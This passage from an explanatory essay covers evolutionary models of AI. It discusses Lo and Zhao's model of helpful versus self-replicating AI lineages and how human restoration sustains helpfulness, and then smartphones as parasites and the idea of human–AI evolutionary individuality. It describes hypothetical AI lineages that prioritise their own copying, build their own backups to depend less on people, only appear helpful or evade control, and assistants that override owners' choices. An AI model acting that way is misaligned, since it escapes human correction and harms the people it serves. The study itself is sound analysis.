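Prices mostly reward a system while it works, but Lo and Zhao consider what happens when it breaks. Copies of one model share weights, infrastructure and suppliers, so one fault can bring them all down. OpenAI reported running roughly 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. If people restore the systems that have helped them and leave the others broken, being helpful insures a system against such failures.

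When copies of an agent face the same risk, selection can favour behaviour that looks wasteful for each copy. In an example from *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026), the environment rewards completing a task in 80% of generations and following a rule of conduct in the other 20%. Copies that take the wrong action leave no descendants. A copy that always completes the task succeeds 80% of the time, but a lineage of such copies dies out in the first generation that rewards the rule. A lineage in which 80% of the copies complete the task and 20% follow the rule always has survivors and grows fastest in the long run, although each copy succeeds only 68% of the time.

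Lo and Zhao apply this to two kinds of AI behaviour. A self-directed instance uses all its resources to make more copies of itself. A helpful instance, which they call aligned, gives up some copies to provide people with a service. Suppose a generation is normal with probability 0.9, and in a normal generation a helpful instance leaves 1.5 copies and a self-directed one leaves 2. In the other generations, a shared failure occurs and people restore mostly the helpful instances, so a helpful instance leaves 0.8 copies and a self-directed one leaves 0.05.

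| Share of behaviour that is helpful | Copies per instance, normal generation | Copies per instance, shared failure | Descendants of one instance after nine normal generations and one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 0.05 | 26 |
| 34% | 1.83 | 0.305 | 70 |
| All | 1.50 | 0.80 | 31 |

On average, a self-directed lineage leaves the most copies in a generation, about 1.8 for each instance, compared with 1.7 for the mixed one. But one failure wipes out most of what it has gained, and growth compounds, as it did for the gambler who staked only part of her wealth. If *f* is the helpful share, the long-run growth rate is

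0.9 × log(2 − 0.5f) + 0.1 × log(0.05 + 0.75f)

This is highest when f is 0.34. Selection can therefore keep a third of behaviour helpful without any instance intending to please anyone.

The advantage comes from people treating the two kinds of instance differently. If self-directed instances left 0.4 copies after a failure instead of 0.05, the best share would be zero. Helpful instances would still leave twice as many copies after a failure, but failures are too rare for that to offset the disadvantage of helping the rest of the time. Helpfulness disappears once self-directed instances leave more than about 0.25 copies after a failure.

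Selection also wouldn't favour helpful systems just because they made humanity richer and better able to maintain AI. Every lineage would share that benefit, including those that contributed nothing, but only the helpful ones would use resources to provide it.

### Accurate helpers and self-sufficient systems

Lo and Zhao derive the best helpful share for any set of numbers. When people help only after failures, their formula amounts to

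Best share = p/c − (1 − p) × (1 − s + k) / (2s − 1)

A result below zero means no helpfulness, and one above 1 means full helpfulness. The formula has four inputs:

- *p* is the chance of a shared failure in each generation.
- *c* is the share of its normal copies that an instance gives up by helping.
- *s* is how accurately people direct their support. They restore a helpful instance with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s.
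- *k* is how well systems can restore themselves, as a fraction of what people can do for them.

In the example, p is 0.1 and c is 0.25, so p/c is 0.40. People restore the right instances 94% of the time, which takes off 0.06 and leaves 0.34.

In the example, helpfulness survives only if people are accurate enough and systems aren't too good at restoring themselves. If systems can't restore themselves at all, people have to be right more than 76% of the time. If systems can restore themselves a fifth as well as people can, people have to be right more than 87% of the time. Once systems can do so about 44% as well, no helpfulness survives, even if people are always right. The limits are tighter when failures are rarer. Lo and Zhao calculate that with a 2% chance of failure and a 10% cost of helping, helpfulness ends when *k* reaches about 0.20.

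Selection may push systems towards these limits. A lineage that puts some of its resources into its own backups needs people less. In the example, each 1% of resources that a lineage devotes to helping people yields 0.03 extra copies after a failure. If the same 1% yielded more when put into backups, selection would keep the backups and eliminate helpfulness all at once. Even without new technology, the number of systems can grow while the number of people able to repair them stays the same. Each instance then gets less human support, so its own ability to recover, however modest, matters more.

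People can also reward helpful systems while everything is working, which acts something like a price. If perfectly targeted rewards gave helpful instances 25% more copies in normal times, they would fully offset the disadvantage of helping in the example, and selection would favour full helpfulness however rare failures were. If people were right about which instances were helpful only 90% of the time, the reward would have to be about 31% more copies.

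If the 34% lineage started a thousand times rarer than a fully self-directed rival, it would need at least 68 generations on average to catch up. Lo and Zhao define a generation as one cycle of training and deployment, which lasts from about three months to a year. Catching up would therefore take at least 17 years with the shortest generations and at least 68 with the longest.

### Who does the checking?

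Somebody has to find out which systems have been helpful before restoring them, and that takes time and money. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use AI systems and the same outage hits all of them. Some hospitals identify without error which systems served patients well, and the others restore systems at random. If the failure rate and cost of helping are the same as in the example, and no system restores itself, the best helpful share depends on how many hospitals check.

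| Hospitals that check | Best helpful share |
|---|---|
| All | 40% |
| 80% | 29% |
| 60% | 10% |
| Half | 0% |

A hospital that stops checking saves the whole cost, while the systems' behaviour hardly changes, because the other 999 hospitals have far more influence on it. If every hospital reasons this way, none of them checks and they all lose the benefit. Economists call a benefit like this a public good, because it is hard to stop people who don't pay for it from enjoying it. Street lighting is a common example.

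The table also shows why a gradual start is difficult. When fewer than about 53% of hospitals check, the best share is zero, so the few that do check gain nothing from it. Lo and Zhao find that checking can sustain itself only if enough participants already check and those who check keep enough of the benefit for themselves. A hospital might keep some of the benefit if the systems it restored treated its own patients better than other hospitals' patients.

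In the model, checking is an inherited trait that dies out because people who check have slightly fewer descendants. The incentive to leave checking to others doesn't depend on inheritance, so it can also arise among hospitals, although inheritance seems an odd way to describe institutions that can change policy quickly. The usual remedy, paying one body to check for everyone, doesn't depend on inheritance either.

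Restricting systems that people judge to be self-directed is not a complete substitute. Lo and Zhao find that when these judgements are imperfect, very harsh penalties can favour systems that only appear helpful or that evade control. They also find that any real helpfulness may fade after the restrictions end.

Later training can also undo good behaviour. In the model by Brennan and colleagues, an agent learns from experience how often its environment rewards each kind of action. If people reward good conduct, the agent learns it, and the more it has learned, the harder that learning is to reverse. But training that rewards only task completion gradually undoes that learning, and does so faster when the agent's memory is limited. A badly designed environment would teach bad conduct just as effectively.

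### When some helpfulness isn't enough

The share that is best for an AI lineage has no particular connection with the share that people need. Suppose that helpful activity does people as much good as self-directed activity does them harm. At 34% helpful, the harm is nearly twice the good. People then lose as AI becomes more common, even though selection keeps a third of its behaviour helpful. In general, and leaving aside what people could achieve without AI, the share they need is

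Required share = harm / (good + harm)

This gives 50% if helpful activity does as much good as self-directed activity does harm, and 25% if it does three times as much. In the second case, 34% would be enough.

Lo and Zhao measure good and harm by their effect on the growth of the human population. In their model, the human population eventually shrinks to nothing when the helpful share stays below what people need and AI can outgrow people without their support. Population growth is a poor measure of most people's interests, as the example of the buried videos about contraception showed.

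If AI can't recover without people, then in the model people never disappear entirely. As people become fewer, each shared failure destroys more of the AI population, and AI does less harm. In intermediate cases, the outcome depends partly on when failures happen. Lo and Zhao simulated 1,000 histories that started identically and differed only in the timing of failures. In 52% of them, the human population became large enough, soon enough, to keep AI sufficiently helpful. Early failures helped because they held back the growth of AI while the human population was still growing.

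Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 random combinations of inputs from ranges chosen for illustration. The best share exceeded the required share in 2.4% of cases when people helped only after failures, and in 36.4% when people also gave rewards worth 20% more copies in normal times. They warn against reading these figures as probabilities, but the comparison does suggest that rewarding good service in normal times works better than helping only after failures.

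### What the models take for granted

The two models reach different conclusions partly because they describe different worlds.

| | Ely and Szentes | Lo and Zhao | What people could measure now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the systems | Firms that seek profit | Nobody in particular; lineages finance their own copies | Ownership, from contracts and company records |
| Can people tell systems apart? | Perfectly, not at all, or through readings with errors | With a given accuracy | Accuracy in tests on systems with known behaviour, but hardly in daily use |
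| Does law exist? | No | Only as limits on copying | Which laws apply, and how often regulators enforce them |
| What counts as a copy | A new machine with its maker's software | A fixed amount of computing power that follows an inherited policy | Computing power, if operators report it |

The most important difference between the two models and the present is ownership. Companies own today's systems, choose which ones to run and can replace their software. Neither model includes a company that makes such choices deliberately, although Lo and Zhao acknowledge that such organisations influence selection. Both models therefore apply better to a future in which systems make and finance their own successors than to a feed or a trading program.

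Most of the numbers needed to answer this question are missing. Lo and Zhao say that the risk of shared failure, the accuracy of human support, the ability of systems to restore themselves and the effect of AI on population growth are all difficult to estimate. There is no record of shared failures to count, because in the model a shared failure destroys every instance that isn't restored. An ordinary outage, after which the same software starts up again, doesn't qualify. The noise in Ely and Szentes's readings is no easier to estimate, since buyers don't yet receive such readings.

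The 34% in the example depends on the assumption that instances of the same lineage act independently, so that some help while others don't. If they all act alike in each generation, the lineage can't spread its risk, and selection favours either always helping or never helping. Always helping wins with the original numbers, but never helping would win if self-directed instances left 0.07 copies after a failure instead of 0.05. For independent instances, the same change would only lower the best share from 34% to 31%. Developers could test which assumption is closer to the truth by giving many copies of a model the same choice between helping and copying, and counting how often they all choose alike.

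## Are these systems parasites, partners or tools?

In Lo and Zhao's model, people keep AI systems running, and the systems make the human population grow or shrink. Biologists classify close relationships between species in a similar way, by how each species affects the other's fitness.

| Relationship | Guest's fitness | Host's fitness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutualism | Rises | Rises | Gut bacteria that help an animal digest its food |
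| Commensalism | Rises | Stays the same | Barnacles that ride on a whale |
| Parasitism | Rises | Falls | Head lice |

The comparison is with life without the partner. It doesn't matter which side gains more, so a very lopsided bargain still counts as mutualism.

A relationship can move from one class to another. Open Forum's *The six-legged smart phone*, an article by the philosopher Rachael Brown and the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks, describes the cleaner wrasse of the Great Barrier Reef. These small fish eat dead skin and parasites from larger fish, but sometimes cheat by nipping them. If a cleaning benefits a badly infested fish by 6 units and each nip harms it by 2, a visit with two nips leaves the fish 2 units better off, and a visit with four leaves it 2 units worse off. A fish with few parasites might gain only 3 units from the cleaning, so two nips would leave it 1 unit worse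 off. The larger fish may chase a cheating wrasse away or stop visiting it. Biologists call this policing, and it helps keep the relationship mutualistic.

### Is a smartphone part of its user's mind?

Brown and Brooks wrote the article to explain their paper *Smartphones: Parts of Our Minds? Or Parasites?* (*Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, 2025). The first half of the title refers to the theory of extended cognition. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Extended Cognition* (2019), the theory takes literally the idea that your mind is "on" your smartphone.

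The best-known argument that a tool can be part of a person's mind comes from Andy Clark and David Chalmers. They imagine a man called Otto, who has a failing memory and writes addresses in a notebook. They reason that if we would call a process thinking when it happened in the head, we should also call it thinking when it happens outside. Otto's notebook does for him what memory does for other people, so it is part of his mind. A phone that holds somebody's appointments, maps and photographs seems to qualify just as easily.

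Brown and Brooks object that a phone's activity reflects "at least in part, the goals and desires of the companies" behind the phone and its apps (quoted in Downes, 2025). In ANU's *Smartphones* (2025), Brown says that phones frequently thwart their users' goals in order to achieve those of the companies. If Otto's notebook opened to an advertisement whenever he looked up an address, we might hesitate to call it his memory.

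Something that works against a person can still be part of her. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the impulsive self that keeps scrolling is part of the viewer's own mind. Fabry and Bruineberg (2022), in *Extended mind-wandering*, argue that using a phone when one should be doing something else has much in common with ordinary mind-wandering. A harsher example is the flour beetle gene *Medea*, which spreads by killing some of its carriers' young but is as much a part of the beetle as any other gene.

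In *The Extended Cuckoo*, Spurrett argues that we can accept extended cognition and still worry about exploitation, because if people do some of their thinking with objects outside their heads, others can tamper with those objects. He imagines a reed warbler that puts a marker in its nest after each feeding trip and stops for the day once there are three markers. A cuckoo chick could keep the warbler bringing food by repeatedly throwing a marker out. A feed with no last page does something similar to a viewer who meant to stop at the end, even if her phone is part of her mind.

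### Parasitic, at least some of the time

Brown and Brooks think people's relationship with smartphones began as a mutualism, because phones helped them stay in touch and find their way. As phones became nearly indispensable, some popular apps came to serve the interests of their makers and advertisers more than those of their users. The harms Brown and Brooks list are lost sleep, weaker offline relationships and mood disorders. They claim only that the relationship is parasitic at least some of the time. Brown stresses in ANU Reporter's *Is your smartphone helping you think or thinking for you* how much phones have helped people with disabilities or diabetes.

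A system that serves the company more faithfully than the user is a parasite only if the user would be better off without it. Brown suggests that people using their phones should ask whether someone else is benefiting more than they are. Suppose a company earns £40 a year from a woman who gets £10 worth of amusement from its app. The company benefits more than she does, but she is still better off than she would be without the app.

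It also helps to judge each app separately, because an app can be parasitic even when the phone as a whole is not. Suppose maps, banking and messages benefit a user by 10 units, and a feed on the same phone harms her by 3. The phone still leaves her 7 units better off, so she sensibly keeps it, and the feed stays within reach.

According to Brown and Brooks, a host can keep a partner from exploiting it only if it can detect the exploitation and respond, usually by withdrawing something the partner needs. A reef fish can do both, since it can chase off a wrasse that nips it. Both are harder for a phone user. Companies don't advertise the features they design to keep her scrolling, and they use the record of her scrolling to improve those features. Even if she notices, she may struggle to give up the phone if she relies on it to remember things, or if her bank and government expect her to use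 an app.

Other people's choices can also trap a user. Brown studies what biologists call cultural fitness traps, in which a rewarding technology becomes so embedded in a society that individuals struggle to opt out of it. For example, a fifteen-year-old might rate her evenings at 5 out of 10 when she and all her classmates use the same video feed. If she alone quit, she would miss most of what her friends talk about, and her rating would fall to 4. If the whole class quit, it would rise to 6. She is right to stay on the feed while her classmates use it, although everyone in the class would be better off without it.

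Brown and Brooks conclude that individual choice can't reliably solve the problem. They favour collective measures such as Australia's ban on social media for children, limits on app features known to be addictive, and restrictions on collecting and selling personal data. The case for such laws seems strongest where users can't easily leave, and weaker for an adult who could delete one app and lose almost nothing.

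### Device, software or firm?

A parasite such as a louse feeds on its host and reproduces, but a phone does not make more phones. If there is a parasite, it could be the device, the software or the firm, though none of them fits the term perfectly.

Factories make more copies of a phone that sells well, and engineers install a successful ranking model on more servers. The phone's design and the model therefore have fitness in the sense that they leave copies, but neither gains anything from being copied. The firm gains money, but Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, points out that businesses vary and compete without ordinarily reproducing in the evolutionary sense. In a louse, by contrast, the same animal feeds and reproduces.

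One of Dawkins's ideas may fit better. An organism's phenotype is the set of effects its genes have on its body and behaviour. In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), Dawkins argued that biologists should also count effects outside the body. A beaver's dam results from beaver genes just as its teeth do. The effects can also include another animal's behaviour. Some cuckoo chicks call so rapidly that they may sound like several chicks, and the reed warblers raising them respond by bringing more food. Reed warblers in England do this even when the calls come from a recording, whatever is in the nest. Dawkins would say that cuckoo genes have an effect in the reed warbler's body.

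On this reading, the firm corresponds to the cuckoo, the feed to the cuckoo's call, and the viewer to the reed warbler. This version of the analogy doesn't require the feed to reproduce, because a cuckoo's call doesn't reproduce either.

The comparison still isn't exact because, as Spurrett notes, extended phenotypes have to arise by natural selection. Genes for rapid calling spread among cuckoos because the calling worked, whereas people at a company can plan a feed. Spurrett therefore predicts more broadly, without relying on genes, that manipulation will probably occur if it brings its producer a net benefit and some process of selection can lead to it. He counts a firm's research and development as one such process.

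Companies can search much more effectively for ways to manipulate people than cuckoos can for ways to manipulate their host birds. Each small step towards the cuckoo's present call had to help cuckoos reproduce, but a company can use its profits to fund prototypes that don't work yet. It can also test new versions on some of its users, and it may improve them faster than schools and legislatures can respond.

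The philosopher Kim Sterelny, whose work on hostile environments Spurrett builds on, is less worried about information that many people share. Sharing makes such information more reliable, and changing the maps in an underground station to mislead one passenger would be expensive. Spurrett replies that a casino's owner controls everything the gamblers see, and that a company can have similar control inside an app. A personalised feed seems especially vulnerable to manipulation, because each viewer sees a different one and nobody else can notice what is wrong with hers.

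His prediction depends on what manipulation costs, though, and a large enough fine could make it unprofitable.

### Fewer children or worse lives

Biologists measure the harm a parasite does by how much it lowers its host's fitness. The harms that Brown and Brooks list are mostly to wellbeing, which can fall without any change in how many children people have. The example of the hip operation showed that fitness is a poor measure of people's interests, but measuring harm by wellbeing makes "parasite" partly a metaphor.

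Hosts evolve defences against parasites because those without them leave fewer offspring. If a feed makes people sleep less but doesn't affect how many children they have, natural selection won't make their descendants more resistant to it.

Even if it did cost them children, the defence would come slowly. Breeders estimate how much a trait will change in one generation with the formula

Change = heritability × selection differential

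The selection differential is a trait's average among parents, counting each parent once per child, minus its average in the whole population. Suppose half of all people are easily hooked and have 1.8 children each, while the rest have 2.0. Easily hooked people then make up 1.8/3.8 = 47.4% of parents counted this way, so the differential is −2.6 percentage points. If heritability is 0.3, their share of the population falls from 50% to 49.2% in one generation. A company could redesign its feed hundreds of times in those 25 or 30 years, so any useful defence would have to come from learning, law or better design.

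Brooks takes up the separate question of whether AI affects how many children people have in a 2024 theoretical paper, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Influence Human Evolution?* Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, says that phones already affect human fitness, and mentions their influence on health and the choice of partners. That is plausible, but these influences could raise or lower the number of births. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare births over many years among otherwise similar people with and without a given system.

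### A person and an AI as one individual

Parasites and their hosts remain separate, but two partners can join so completely that they reproduce as one. The complex cells of plants and animals arose this way, when two ancient microbes merged. One gave rise to the nucleus and the other to the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy. Biologists call this an evolutionary transition in individuality. Other such transitions produced many-celled bodies from single cells and bee colonies from solitary insects.

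Rainey, an evolutionary biologist, argues that people and AI devices could go through a similar transition. Lewontin's three principles would have to apply to each pair of person and device, which means that pairs would have to differ, leave new pairs at different rates, and resemble the pairs they came from. People already vary, reproduce and pass on their traits, but their devices don't reproduce. Rainey's solution is to require that everyone has an AI device and that the contents of parents' devices are copied to their children's. A child who resembles her parents would then also have an assistant that resembles theirs.

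Rainey calls an outside condition like this rule a scaffold. He illustrates the idea with an experiment on two strains of bacteria that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. Researchers filled 60 small wells with an equal mixture of the two. Every 48 hours they chose 30 wells, moved two samples of about 100 cells from each into fresh wells, and discarded the rest. The green strain grew faster, and when the researchers chose wells at random, it had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they chose the wells closest to an equal mixture, both strains survived, because selection among the wells overcame the green strain's advantage within them.

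Rainey expects continued selection to make partners dependent on each other until they no longer need the scaffold. For people and AI, this is a forecast based on theory. Families also differ from the wells, where the researchers selected directly for an equal mixture. Under the copying rule, an assistant would spread by helping its owners have more children than other people, whether or not it improved their lives.

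Rainey and Michael Hochberg extended the argument in a 2025 opinion piece. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Bownds, 2025) reproduces its opening. Rainey and Hochberg consider an AI that is spread throughout society and persists without replicating, though it may modify its own code. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) lists the early signs they see: AI already influences people's choice of partners and careers, people train AI that then changes their behaviour, and they rely on it more and more. But these are signs of influence and dependence, which can exist without people and AI reproducing as a unit, as people's dependence on the electricity grid shows.

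Rainey's 2026 paper largely accepts this limit. It describes three ways in which AI might affect human evolution:

- A persistent AI changes which people do well but has no offspring. Rainey thinks current language models broadly fit this description. It might prepare the way for a new individual, but wouldn't create one by itself.
- AI lineages reproduce on their own, as Müller, Steels and Szathmáry fear, and some form partnerships with people. Conflicts between the partners would probably need policing.
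- Children inherit AI from their parents, as under the copying rule. Rainey considers this the clearest candidate for a new individual.

He calls the last kind of transition "autogenic", because the new part comes from within the lineage it joins. People might overlook such a change, since the new part would at first look like an ordinary product or tool. Transmissible cancers show that something produced inside a lineage can begin to evolve on its own. The facial tumours of Tasmanian devils descend from a devil's own cells but now pass from one devil to another. These tumours still harm their hosts, though, so they are not a precedent for a partnership.

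Rainey also suggests that companies could begin to reproduce if AI stored their routines and knowledge in a form that could be copied to a new site. The new business would recruit its own staff and keep those who complied with the system. Restaurant chains already use manuals in a similar way, so AI might only make the copying more exact.

### Why shared fate doesn't protect freedom

If people and AI could reproduce only together, an AI that left its owners childless would die out. This would protect people's ability to reproduce, but not their other interests. Mitochondria share the fate of their host cells, yet they have lost most of their genes and the nucleus controls them. Rainey warns that people could end up in the same position. Nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees that the partner that began the process will end up in charge, even if it built the other one.

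Suppose one kind of assistant lets its owner choose her own job and partner, and families with it average 2.0 children. Another kind makes those choices for her, and families with it average 2.2. If children always inherit their parents' kind, the ratio of controlling assistants to the other kind grows by 10% each generation, reaching about 2.6 times its starting value after ten. This happens even if everyone with a controlling assistant would rather make those choices herself.

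Hochberg says that such a transformation need not be threatening, because past losses of autonomy led to more complex and stable forms of organisation. But the individuals that lose autonomy may benefit little from that stability. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025), the aim should be to integrate people with AI cooperatively while maintaining human agency, but those two aims conflict in the example.

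In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) adds that a human–AI pair could have some properties of an evolutionary individual without being a single thinker. The person in such a pair might keep her own wishes and, unlike a mitochondrion, could resent being overruled.

Rainey's more immediate worry is whoever controls the copying. A government or religious group could insert algorithms that steer people towards its own goals. That danger doesn't depend on evolution, because the first generation of children would already receive the altered assistants.

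### Classifying one feed

In the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, Rainey says that evolutionary theory can help to distinguish a tool from a partner, and a partner from a component of a new individual. For a video feed, with wellbeing as the measure of harm, the observations could look like this:

| Class | What researchers would observe |
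|---|---|
| Tool | Viewers decide what the feed ranks for and can change it or stop easily |
| Mutualist | The operator gains, and viewers are better off than they would be without the feed |
| Commensal | The operator gains, and viewers are neither better nor worse off |
| Parasite | The operator gains, and viewers are worse off |
| Part of a new individual | Children inherit their parents' version, and families with different versions leave different numbers of children |

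An ordinary commercial feed isn't a tool in this sense, because the company sets the objective. It isn't part of a new individual either, since a child doesn't inherit her version from her parents. To choose among the other three classes, researchers would have to take the feed away from randomly chosen people and see how they fared. The experiment on X can't settle this, because it compared two rankings and everyone still had a feed.

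Suppose researchers turned the feed off for two months for some adults, some individual pupils and some whole school classes, and asked everyone to rate their evenings out of 10.

| | With the feed | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 6.3 | 6.0 |
| Pupils who lose it alone | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Whole classes that lose it together | 5.0 | 6.0 |

The feed would be a mutualist for the adults but a parasite on the school classes. If the researchers had tested only individual pupils, they would have called it a mutualist for teenagers too.

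They could also give some classes a version of the feed that stops at eleven at night. If those pupils rated their evenings at 6.5, better than with the full feed or with none, the late hours would be like the wrasse's nips. A rule against late-night use would then serve the pupils better than a ban on the feed.
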